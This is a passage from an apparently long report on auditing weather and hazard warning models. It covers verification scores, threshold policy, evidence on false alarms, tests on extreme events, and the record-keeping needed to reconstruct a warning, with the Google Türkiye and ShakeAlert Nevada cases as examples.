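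A supplier could also quote the false alarm *rate*, which is the 25 false alarms divided by the 980 days without a flood, or only 2.6 per cent. Its name differs by one word from the false alarm *ratio*, which is 62.5 per cent. An auditor should therefore ask for the four counts, from which anyone can calculate all of these scores.

The US National Weather Service sorts its tornado warnings into the same four boxes (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*). Forecasters warn of about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes, and about three in four of their warnings are false alarms (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*). Some of those false alarms had a real tornado nearby, because the service counts a warning as false if the tornado touched down outside the warned area or after the warning expired. It also counts a warning as false if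 nobody could confirm a tornado. Changing these rules would change the scores even if the forecasts stayed the same, so an agency needs to set the rules before it sees the results.

Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no. The Brier score measures these forecasts by taking the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a flood, 0 for none), squaring it, and averaging over all days. A forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.01 on a dry day and 0.81 on a flood day, and lower is better. If the true chance of a flood is *q* and the model states *p*, the expected score is

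*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so a developer cannot expect to gain by overstating or understating the probabilities. Auditors also check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often floods then happen.

### The price of a warning

A probability leads to a warning only when it passes a threshold, and lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms. The cost-loss rule, given earlier for automatic triggers, sets the threshold at *C*/*L*, the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. If protecting a town costs 1 million and prevents a loss of 20 million, the threshold is 5 per cent.

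Over the 1,000 days, acting on the model's 40 warnings would have cost 40 million, and the five floods it missed would have cost another 100 million, for a total of 140 million. Never acting would have cost 400 million, and protecting the town every day would have cost 1,000 million. Using the model would therefore have saved the town at least 260 million, even though most of its warnings were false.

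If a lower threshold had produced 100 warnings and caught 19 of the 20 floods, the false alarm ratio would have risen to 81 per cent, but the total cost would have fallen to 120 million. The cost would have fallen because one in 15 of the additional warnings caught a flood, and one in 20 was enough to break even. If protection cost 5 million per warning, however, the lower threshold would be more expensive, at 520 million compared with 300 million for the original. A warning issued at exactly the 5 per cent threshold should be false 19 times out of 20, so people who receive it may think the model has failed even when it is working as the agency intended.

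Verification cannot determine *C* and *L*. Someone has to put a figure on a day's lost trade, the risk of moving patients, and a death. Someone also has to decide whose costs count, since the households that evacuate may not be the ones whose homes flood. The threshold is therefore a policy choice, and a named official or body needs to be responsible for it and able to give reasons for it. Anyone who later challenges a trigger model will need to know whether they are disputing its probabilities or the choice of threshold.

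American tornado forecasters have in effect accepted more missed tornadoes in exchange for fewer false alarms. Lim and colleagues note that the hit rate, the false alarm ratio and the length of notice have all fallen since 2012, which reflects more emphasis on reducing false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes one expert as saying that forecasters' skill had not changed and that they were using a higher threshold. Anyone who looked at only the hit rate or only the false alarm ratio would have seen a decline or an improvement, depending on which they chose.

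### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

The simple rule leaves out any effect of a false alarm on the response to the next warning. If each false alarm reduces the value of future responses by *T*, acting costs *C* + (1 − *p*)*T* on average, and the threshold becomes (*C* + *T*)/(*L* + *T*). With *T* at half a million, the threshold rises from 5 to about 7.3 per cent. Researchers disagree, however, about whether *T* is large, small or close to zero.

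The strongest evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings comes from casualties. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, more people died where the recent false alarm ratio was higher. A rise of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. False alarms and length of notice had effects of about the same size, which suggests the weather service could not save lives simply by trading one for the other. But deaths are an indirect measure of whether people ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways the statistics did not capture.

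Trainor and colleagues asked people, within a month of a tornado warning, what they had done in response. A higher false alarm ratio in a county predicted less protective action. But it did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, so it is unclear how the ratio could have influenced them. Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States and found no link between the actual ratio and protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take shelter. However, the ratio averaged about 87 per cent in participants' counties, and about 30 per cent of participants lived where every warning had been false. The survey might have missed a real effect because the ratio varied so little.

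*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (2026) reports a third pattern, from a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan. Their beliefs about how common false alarms were again had no significant relationship to the actual false alarm ratio, but those who thought false alarms were frequent were less likely to evacuate. The effect was weaker among people who felt relieved or pleased when a flood did not come.

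Misses can damage trust too. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* (2026) reports that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, to be justified even though no eruption followed, whereas the failure to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985 drew lasting criticism. The paper suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk rather than as predictions of an eruption. That suits a 5 per cent threshold much better, since the chance of an eruption can be as low as 5 per cent when an alert is issued. The present evidence gives an agency reason to explain its false alarms and survey its own public, but hardly justifies a large rise in the threshold.

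### How little twenty floods can show

The hit rate of 75 per cent is based on only 20 floods, and a different 20 could have given a different figure. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by the standard Wilson method, runs from about 53 to 89 per cent, so the model may catch barely more than half of all floods or nearly nine in ten.

A perfect record over a few events is also weak evidence. If the true miss rate is *m* and the floods are independent of each other, the chance of catching ten in a row is (1 − *m*)¹⁰, which is still 5 per cent when *m* is about 26 per cent. A model that misses one flood in four could plausibly have a perfect score after ten. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 per cent, an agency would need 59 floods without a miss. This would take eight years on the imaginary river, which floods unusually often, and 59 years on a river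 that floods once a year.

It is also hard to tell which of two models is better from a small number of floods. Suppose an old model caught 15 of 20 floods and a new one catches 18, including the same 15. If the models were equally good, each of the three floods that only one model caught would be equally likely to have been caught by either. One model would then catch all three and the other miss them a quarter of the time, by chance alone.

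Pooling many rivers gives more events to check a model against, but the events aren't all independent. One storm can flood 30 gauges in a night, and a model that misjudges the storm may fail at all of them. The pooled figure can also hide poor performance in one valley, where residents are likely to care more about their own river than about the national average.

### New versions and re-runs of old weather

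Learned models rarely stay in service long enough to build up a record. ECMWF launched version 2 of AIFS about 15 months after the first version. The imaginary river would flood about nine times in that period, and a model that caught all nine floods could still have a long-run miss rate of 28 per cent. The count then restarts with the new version. The old record keeps some value, because successive versions share much of their design and training data, but nobody can say how much without testing the new version.

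The usual way to check a new version is to run it on past weather. This is practical for learned models because they can produce a forecast in minutes on a single processor, and re-running several years gives far more events to check than waiting for new ones. But the results are less reliable if the test data overlap with the training data. For example, a model trained on data from the 2014 floods has an unfair advantage in forecasting them.

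Google DeepMind and its partners, including the US National Hurricane Center, took unusual care in testing WeatherNext Cyclones, an AI model for tropical storms. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers settled all design choices using storms from 2022 and then tested on storms from 2023 to 2025. For each test year they retrained the model on data up to the end of the year before, which is close to what a forecaster would have had at the time. Strictly speaking, this tests the method used to build the model, since the retrained copies are not identical to the model that later goes into service.

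Starting data can also make a re-run look better than live use. Many re-runs start from ERA5, whose midnight and noon analyses include observations made up to nine hours later, compared with three hours for ECMWF's operational forecast. Live forecasts also arrive late. The WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts take about six and a half hours to appear, so Alet and colleagues scored most of them as if a forecaster had only the run from six hours earlier. Not every benchmark makes such adjustments. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026), which tests whether six AI models reproduce the physical structure of extreme weather, starts them from ERA5 but starts the American physics-based model from its own operational data, and states that this difference is part of the comparison.

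A re-run can therefore replace much of the waiting, but it cannot replace a live trial. It does not show what happens when a gauge fails or a data feed stops, or how forecasters would have improved or worsened the model's output. It also cannot test the model on weather that has not happened yet.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Unprecedented weather is the hardest case for a warning system, and a model fitted to past weather may well handle it badly. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, using an AI weather model called FourCastNet. They removed from its training data every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which took out a quarter of the samples and roughly every cyclone of Category 3 or above. For comparison, they trained some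 copies of the model on the full data and others on data with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. They then tested all the copies on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The copies trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. In the copies trained without them, storms barely deepened below 980 hectopascals, although Category 5 in these data begins at 970. If a forecast started from a storm that was already very strong, these copies weakened it. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a devastating one, and nothing in the output suggested an error. All the copies scored about the same on ordinary weather, so an auditor who looked only at average scores would have passed the ones that dangerously underestimated strong storms.

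The model did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data. It could still forecast some strong storms there, apparently by learning from similar storms elsewhere. So a flood with no precedent in one country may still resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data. GraphCast's good forecast of the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 may be an example.

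At first, evidence from real records favoured physics-based models. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at a point on land passed its 1979–2017 record for that month. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, many of them at neighbouring points in the same heatwave. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast on ordinary days, but the physics-based forecast was more accurate for records at almost all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

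Testing a model only on days when a record was broken can bias the result. If an auditor looked only at the 20 flood days in the table, a model that warned every day would appear perfect. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To check for this bias, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases selected by what the models had forecast and got a similar result.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) objects to the comparison on other grounds. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested were trained in a way that pulls their forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes, which is also why many AI models smooth out uncertain storms. A single run of a physics-based model shows just one possible outcome. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36 or 42 degrees, the average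 is 39, which is below a record of 40. A forecast of 39 may still contain information about the extreme heat. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports this. It scores the information in a single forecast rather than the number the forecast gives, and finds more potential accuracy in the AI models, including for record-breaking events.

Wessel and colleagues then compared ensembles from two of Google's AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for heat over land in 2022. The AI ensembles did better in every region and at every lead time. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, so a forecaster relying on it would have had no hint of them. For WeatherNext 2 the share was 9 to 17 per cent. The AI probabilities were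 also close to the observed frequencies, while records happened about one and a half times as often as the physics-based ensemble implied. An official who acts only when the probability reaches 5 per cent would not have acted on a 4 per cent forecast from that ensemble, even though the real chance was nearer 6 per cent.

National services usually correct an ensemble statistically before they use it. With such a correction, the physics-based ensemble missed as few records as the AI systems did, but it forecast about 1.4 times as many records as occurred. It still scored worse than the AI systems on measures that count both missed records and false alarms.

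The study's results also depend heavily on which data are used as the truth. Land points broke heat records 622,799 times in 2022 according to ERA5 and 795,818 times according to ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. When judged by ERA5, the two AI systems lost much of their lead and fell behind on some scores. Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, and the AI systems again came out ahead. But about half of the station records were higher than every AI forecast, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble. An agency that reports a miss rate should say which measurements it used, because the same model can miss a tenth of records or half of them depending on that choice.

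Tropical cyclone forecasting has recently shifted in a similar way. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the model underlying WeatherNext 2 forecast position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, but the peak winds it forecast were still too weak. This was probably partly because the ERA5 data used to train it underestimate the strongest winds. Alet and colleagues addressed this by also training WeatherNext Cyclones on expert records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its five-day position error averaged 230 kilometres, against 370 for ECMWF's ensemble, and it forecast wind strength better than the specialised American hurricane model. Overall, it gave about a day's more notice for the same accuracy.

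A model that is accurate on average can still do badly on particular kinds of event. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an older AI model, predicted typhoon tracks better overall than physics-based models from 2020 to 2024, but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023. One way to look for such weaknesses in advance is to simulate rare storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the simulated storm turned west towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. An agency could use such storms to stress-test a warning model, but it would have no observed outcome to score the model against.

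The newest AI models have the better record on extreme heat and cyclone tracks, so these studies no longer support a general claim that AI models fail on extremes. Wessel and colleagues caution that they examined one variable in one year, and that their results do not rule out trouble with weather far outside the training data, the condition Sun and colleagues created. Extreme rain is the most serious gap for flood warnings. Zhang and colleagues left it out because ERA5's rainfall data is too unreliable to check forecasts against, and Wessel and colleagues regard the question as open.

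### Who runs public comparisons

Developers ran some of these tests on their own models, so a buyer or a court may reasonably want results from someone else. The cleanest test collects forecasts before the event, so that no model can have trained on the answer. ECMWF does this in the AI Weather Quest, a competition for forecasts three and four weeks ahead. Teams divide the historical range of temperature, rainfall or pressure at each place into five equally likely bands and state a probability for each. They submit on a Thursday, and ECMWF's *The AI Weather Quest* gives day 37 as the date for publishing the scores. More than 80 teams have entered over 150 models. ECMWF posts the rankings on public leaderboards and releases the submitted forecasts as open data, so anyone who doubts a ranking can recalculate it.

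Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from the AI Weather Quest* that machine learning that corrected physics-based forecasts gave the best results in the first three-month season. ECMWF's *Newsletter #188* reports that more teams beat the baseline of quoting historical frequencies over the year. Even this simple baseline was hard to beat, which shows how difficult these forecasts are. The competition covers weekly conditions, so a good ranking is little evidence that a model can forecast flash floods.

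*Empowering WMO Members to leverage AI* (Bouchet, Stav and Honda, 2025) lists several comparisons closer to daily warnings that involve the WMO. The Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project is building a public database of forecasts from AI, physics-based and hybrid systems. ECMWF and the weather services of Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States are taking part. Participants can submit two sets of forecasts for each system, one starting from the same data for every system to isolate the quality of the model, and the other starting from each centre's own data to test what a forecaster would receive. A separate project compares AI nowcasts, and Asian weather services are comparing AI typhoon forecasts, whose tracks have generally been better than those of traditional models. A pilot on river floods brings global forecasts from Google, NASA, ECMWF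 and others to 14 countries, including India, Pakistan and South Africa, and will suggest common ways to verify them.

Researchers also maintain open test sets. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) lets users score a model on all events of one type, on one region or on a single disaster. An inquiry could use it to check whether a model's failure in one storm was typical.

Physics World reports Zhang's concern that technology companies do not make some of the newest models publicly available. Without access to a model, outside testers cannot withhold storms from its training or change one of its inputs. They can still score its forecasts if they have the forecasts and the outcomes. For example, Google has published live forecasts from WeatherNext Cyclones since June 2025, and anyone who saves them can check them against the storms that followed.

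## The records needed to reconstruct a warning

To find out what went wrong on a particular night, investigators need more than the model's score over many floods. They have to reconstruct the warning by running the same model on the same data and tracing the result through every later step until it reached someone's phone. They can do this only if the agency saved the model, the data and a record of each step at the time. England's database of past flood warnings would not be enough, because it left out the forecasts behind them.

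### What to keep

A learned model's forecast depends on the input data, the code, the weights and often random seeds. A seed is the starting number for a program that produces random-looking numbers, which many ensemble models use to make their forecasts differ from one another. After the model runs, the agency may correct its output statistically, compare the result with a threshold and show it to an officer, who may change something before sending the message. A complete record covers all of this. Here is an example for a flood alert in Sallowford, a town on the River Sallow. The alert, town and river are invented.

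| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | River gauge: 1.82 m at 01:30, received 01:34. Rainfall forecast from midnight | What data did the model run on? |
| Model | Version 3.2, with code, weights and the hash of each file | Which model made the forecast? |
| Random seeds | A list of 50 numbers | Can someone produce the same 50 forecasts again? |
| Raw output | 31 of 50 forecasts above the flood level, or 62% | What did the model predict? |
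| Later correction | Minus 6 points for past over-forecasting, leaving 56% | What changed the figure afterwards? |
| Threshold in force | 50%, approved by the head of flood warning on 1 March | Did the forecast call for an alert, and who set that rule? |
| Screen | Saved image from 01:52, showing 56% and a map | What could the officer see? |
| Human change | 02:04, officer removed Mill Lane from the area. Reason given: new flood wall | Who departed from the model, and why? |
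| Message | Full text and area, sent 02:12 | What did residents learn? |
| Delivery | 1,212 phones addressed, 1,140 confirmed, the last at 02:19 | Who received it, and when? |

Suppose water enters Mill Lane at four in the morning and residents complain that nobody warned them. The record shows that the model's alert area included the lane and that the officer removed it because he or she believed the flood wall was high enough. Investigators can start by checking the wall and asking who told the officer it was high enough, without spending weeks examining the model.

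Suppose also that technicians find weeds in the gauge the next day and correct the 01:30 reading from 1.82 to 2.05 metres. If the new value replaces the old one in the database, anyone who reruns the model might get a 90 per cent chance of flooding and conclude that the staff ignored an obvious danger. Rerunning it with the original reading gives 62 per cent, the same result as that night. The agency should keep both values, because the difference between the two results shows how much the weeds affected the forecast.

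The saved screen is useful because officers can only answer for what they were shown. This officer's screen showed a probability and a map, but not that the latest gauge reading was 22 minutes old.

Delivery is harder to record for some channels than for others. A text message can return a receipt from each phone. But emergency alerts to every phone in an area usually go out by cell broadcast, in which a mast transmits to all phones in range and gets no reply. The agency can therefore log only which masts transmitted and when.

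### The Common Alerting Protocol

The warning message is the easiest record to preserve because most of the world's alerting systems can use a common format, the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP). A single CAP file can be used to issue a warning through phones, broadcasters, sirens and websites. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications, adopted CAP version 1.1 as Recommendation X.1303 in 2007, and ITU's *Artificial intelligence for communications* (2025) cites that version. Version 1.2 followed in 2010.

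Five of the format's elements link an alert to whatever the agency sends later. The identifier is a number or code that the sender gives to the message and uses only once. The other elements are the sender, the time sent, the message type and the references, which list the earlier messages that the new one affects. Each reference repeats the earlier message's sender, identifier and time. The Sallowford messages might look like this:

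| Element | First message | Second message | Third message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | SAL-0417 | SAL-0418 | SAL-0421 |
| Sender | sallow-flood-office | sallow-flood-office | sallow-flood-office |
| Sent | 02:12 | 04:20 | 09:40 |
| Message type | Alert | Update | Cancel |
| References | None | sallow-flood-office, SAL-0417, 02:12 | sallow-flood-office, SAL-0418, 04:20 |

Each update or cancellation refers to the earlier message that it replaces or withdraws. An investigator can follow these references back from the 09:40 message to show that Mill Lane first appeared in the alert area at 04:20, after the water had arrived. A phone app can use the same references to remove the old alert from the screen. The type "Cancel" is used both when the danger has passed and when it never existed, so the sender has to explain which in the text.

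CAP has almost no standard elements for recording how the agency arrived at the alert, and none for the model, its version, the input data, the threshold or the officer's changes. An optional "source" element can name an operator or a device. The "certainty" element has only five possible values, and "likely" covers every probability above about 50 per cent, so Sallowford's 56 per cent would look the same as 95 per cent. Agencies can, however, add their own parameters. If the agency added the number of the model run, anyone with the public message could use it to request the matching internal record. Other agencies' software would probably ignore the extra parameter, and that would do no harm.

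### How a replay fails

An agency may keep careful notes and still be unable to repeat its own forecast. This happens most easily with a hosted model, which runs on a vendor's computers. The agency sends data and receives a forecast but never holds the model's weights. The vendor can replace the model without changing its name, and a replay a year later would then test a different model from the one that made the forecast. A version number in the log is of little use if the vendor no longer offers that version. The contract therefore needs to require notice of changes and access to old versions, or a copy of the weights held by a third party.

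Agencies can also lose their own old models when they upgrade. There is little excuse for deleting the weights, since ECMWF's fit in a single file of modest size. Inputs take more room. One GraphCast weather state is about 0.94 gigabytes at four bytes per value, so keeping four states a day would take about 1.4 terabytes a year before compression. Outputs take the most room, since fifty ten-day forecasts of 40 steps each would fill about 1.9 terabytes every time the model ran. An agency could sensibly keep the output for the places it warns and regenerate the rest from the saved weights, inputs and seeds.

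If the seeds are lost, a replay can change whether an alert appears justified. If the chance of flooding under the Sallowford model was 62 per cent, a new set of 50 forecasts would usually give a figure between about 48 and 76 per cent, because 50 is a small sample. A replay with new seeds could therefore fall below the 50 per cent threshold and suggest that the officer had no grounds for an alert.

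Even with every file in place, two machines may produce different results. Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100. Adding another 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the chips that run learned models split long sums among many small processors, and a newer chip or software library may add the pieces in a different order. The differences start tiny but can grow when a model repeatedly uses its own output as input.

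Most of these differences would never affect a decision, but they might near a threshold, since the probability moves by two points when one of Sallowford's 50 forecasts crosses the flood level. The agency can reduce the problem by archiving the software along with the weights and by deciding in advance how close a replay must be to count as a match. It should still save the original output for the warned area, because any other evidence of what the model produced that night depends on a successful replay.

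### Google's alerts in Türkiye

Two earthquake warnings that went wrong show how much investigators can reconstruct in practice. Both systems issued alerts without a person approving each one, so investigators had to rely on stored data to explain what happened. Neither case provides evidence about learned models.

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses phones as earthquake sensors. Stogaitis (2025) explains in *Android Earthquake Alerts* that a phone lying still can detect the first, faster waves of an earthquake and report them to a server. The server combines reports from many phones, estimates the location and magnitude, and sends alerts ahead of the slower, more damaging waves. People who can expect light shaking get a "Be Aware" notification, while those who can expect stronger shaking get a "Take Action" alert that fills the screen and sounds an alarm. The Decoder's *Google waited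 over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* reports that the system is based on classic signal-processing rules and that Google was adding AI models to it by 2025.

On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Türkiye at 04:17. Google's Android alert system estimated the magnitude at 4.5 about seven seconds after the earthquake began, and its estimate never rose above 4.9, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. A 7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as a 4.9.

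Google's alert system underestimated the first of two large earthquakes that struck Turkey on the same day and together killed more than 55,000 people. It sent 469 Take Action alerts, although ten million people were close enough to have received one, with up to 35 seconds of notice, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Half a million people got the weaker Be Aware notifications, which do not override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting. The system also underestimated the second earthquake, for which it sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million Be Aware notifications.

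Outsiders could not see these counts at the time. BBC reporters spent months asking people in the affected towns and found nobody who had received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake. According to IntelliNews, Google's product lead told the BBC, "We are confident that this system fired and sent alerts." The statement was accurate, but a count of alerts by type would have shown that it meant little.

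The counts came out in July 2025, almost two and a half years after the earthquakes, when Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025) reported on the system in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, published in *Science*. Both the paper's abstract and Google's blog post about it include the magnitude 7.8 earthquake among those the system detected, without mentioning the failure. The Decoder's summary of the explanation gives three causes: the system stopped revising its estimate too early to register the earthquake's full strength, it relied on too many phones with noisy sensors, and the weaker alerts made phones vibrate, which interfered with their measurements of the ground.

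Google's team changed the algorithm to address all three faults and re-ran it on the stored data from 2023, according to UNDEF's *Las alertas de Google ofrecen advertencias de terremotos rápidas y baratas*, a news story reposted from *Science*. The re-run produced 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. This is good evidence that the changes address this failure, but weaker evidence about the next large earthquake, because the engineers had used the same event to find the faults. The re-run also couldn't fully test the fix for vibration, because phones that were buzzing in 2023 had not recorded clean measurements.

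In April 2025, the updated system detected a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul. Stogaitis reports that the system sent the first alert eight seconds after the earthquake began, and over 11 million alerts in total. The earthquake released about 1/250 as much energy as the one in 2023, so it did not test whether the system still underestimates the very largest earthquakes.

Google evidently had most of the records it needed for its reconstruction. But because Google runs the system, nobody outside the company could do the same reconstruction or speed it up. Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC that it was frustrating to wait so long for the information. Google responds that its alerts supplement national systems rather than replace them. That distinction makes little practical difference to people who rely on the phones in a country with no other earthquake warning.

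### The false alert in Nevada

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system for California, Oregon and Washington. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. Phones as far away as San Francisco received the alert. Project scientist Angie Lux told the New York Times that it was the system's first mistaken warning since it began issuing them in 2019 (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*).

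The AI Incident Database, a public list of failures involving AI, includes the false alert, but ShakeAlert's description of its algorithms contains no learned model. One algorithm requires signals from at least four stations and from 40 per cent of the stations nearby, then uses a formula to convert ground movement into magnitude. Another compares the pattern of shaking with templates calculated in advance. *Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier* (Lux, Henson and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the first algorithm that adds a learned classifier to filter out false signals. This version has run in real time since April 2023, but the Southern California Seismic Network's *Overview of ShakeAlert EEW Algorithms and EEW Operations at Caltech* does not list it among the algorithms in operation in March 2025.

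The first public record was an automatic summary that ShakeAlert (2025) produced five minutes after the first message. It included an event number, the time to a hundredth of a second, the estimated magnitude and a note that the warning had gone to phones through the government's Wireless Emergency Alert system. It also listed the number of stations used as five and the number within 100 kilometres of the epicentre as zero. The zero probably appears because the earthquake catalogue had no epicentre to measure from. A reader could easily take it to mean that no station was nearby, so a record should distinguish a count of zero from a missing value.

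The summary did not identify the five stations or give their readings, so nobody could have found the cause from it. That day, USGS officials told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that they did not know what had happened. Six days later, Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), five members of Congress from California, wrote to ask for the cause and an account of the safeguards. By 12 December, scientists had told the New York Times that a faulty power system at one Nevada station was part of the cause, and that the software should have discarded the bad data.

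USGS published its own account, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), on 13 January, 40 days after the alert. The agency attributed three of the five false readings to faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth to a broken seismometer and the fifth to local noise in a town. Existing safeguards against such signals had proved insufficient. The agency called its analysis preliminary and said it was changing how the software handles false signals.

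The reconstruction was much better than a simple count of five stations reporting shaking, because it showed that three of them shared a communications fault. A useful log therefore has to include the route each reading took. If ShakeAlert kept the five signals, it could also replay them through the learned classifier to check whether the classifier would have rejected them.

USGS explained its mistake far sooner than Google did. Public ownership and pressure from Congress may partly explain the difference. The kind of error probably mattered too, since everyone who received the Nevada alert could soon tell that it was false, whereas people in Türkiye who received no alert had no message to show that anything had gone wrong. An agency that logs only the alerts it sends will likewise have no record of the warnings it missed. It also needs to keep the forecasts that stayed below the threshold,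 at least until it is clear that no disaster followed.

### A pilot that logged each recommendation

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a test of a similar log on a system that does use learned models. Climate RADAR combines weather, river and population data into a risk score, and a large language model, a learned model that writes text, turns the score into advice for residents, volunteers and city staff. Lim tested the system in one city, for flash floods and heatwaves. When staff there asked who would be responsible if the AI gave wrong advice, the developers had the system log every recommendation with the time, the model version and the data sources. For decisions such as sounding citywide sirens, the design also requires an operator's approval and a record of the reasons.

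Lim reports that the logging increased trust among staff, who gave an average rating of 4.4 out of 5, but does not state how many staff took part or how they rated their trust before the logging began. In a separate comparison, trust among 52 people averaged 3.38 with ordinary dashboards and 4.41 with Climate RADAR. That comparison covered the whole system, including clearer instructions and directions to shelters, so it cannot isolate the effect of the log. It also measured trust only over a short period.

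A more basic limitation is that people can trust a log that nobody has ever used. The design includes hashes of the data, the model and the prompt (the instructions given to the language model). An auditor could use these to confirm that a saved file is the original, but not to recover a deleted one. Lim lists changes in the model or prompt among the faults the developers tested for, but gives no separate results for them. Lim also reports no case in which anyone used the log to work out why a recommendation was wrong.

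## The human forecaster as a check on the model

In the Sallowford example, an officer took Mill Lane out of the model's alert area, and the lane then flooded. If the new wall had held, the same decision would have spared residents an unnecessary night away from home. Human review improves warnings only if such changes help more than they hurt, and agencies rarely publish figures that would show whether they do. The US National Hurricane Center is an exception, because it scores its own forecasts and the models' forecasts against the same storms.

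### What a forecaster does with guidance

Every six hours, the centre, part of the National Weather Service, forecasts a storm's position and wind strength at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. In the timetable described in *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the centre starts work on the noon forecast from the noon observations and publishes it at three o'clock. The main American physics-based model does not finish its noon run until about four, so software takes the six in the morning run and shifts it until its prediction for noon matches the storm's actual position and strength.

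Forecasters compare several models adjusted in this way. They also have consensus aids, which combine models, sometimes giving more weight to those with a better record and correcting for known biases. If the models disagree widely, the track is uncertain, and the forecaster needs to know each model's strengths and weaknesses to judge which is more likely to be right. For example, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), ECMWF's AI model predicted storm tracks in 2025 better than its physics-based model but had no skill in predicting wind strength. A forecaster who knows this can use the AI model's track forecasts and disregard its wind forecasts.

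Forecasters also look for results that make no physical sense, such as winds too weak for the pressure at a storm's centre. This check can miss a learned model's errors. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from a model's training data, the model forecast Hurricane Lee as far weaker than it became, but the storm it predicted was physically possible. Only a comparison with other models or with fresh observations would have exposed the error. Local knowledge can also help correct a forecast, as when an English duty officer knows that a tree has fallen into the river channel.

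Finally, what officials decide to tell the public can differ from the forecaster's best estimate. Before Hurricane Isaias reached Florida in October 2026, physics-based models favoured landfall further west, towards Louisiana or Mississippi, while AI models pointed to Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that at 11 a.m. on 7 October the National Hurricane Center moved its track east, though not as far as the Google DeepMind model's. It also issued coastal watches because some of the eastern forecasts showed a stronger and faster storm. The watches therefore allowed for those forecasts before the official track had moved far enough east to match them. Isaias came ashore near Destin about 58 hours after the 11 a.m. update.

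### Days, minutes and seconds

The centre issues hurricane watches about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds, and hurricane warnings about 36 hours before. Three hours of human work would take up about 8 per cent of a 36-hour warning, but all of the notice available for many floods.

| Hazard | Notice | What a person can do before the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | About 36 hours for a warning | Compare models, rewrite the forecast and consult colleagues |
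| Fast flood | Often 30 minutes to a few hours | Check a gauge and the radar, then approve or amend the alert |
| Earthquake | Seconds | Nothing, except to have set the rules beforehand |

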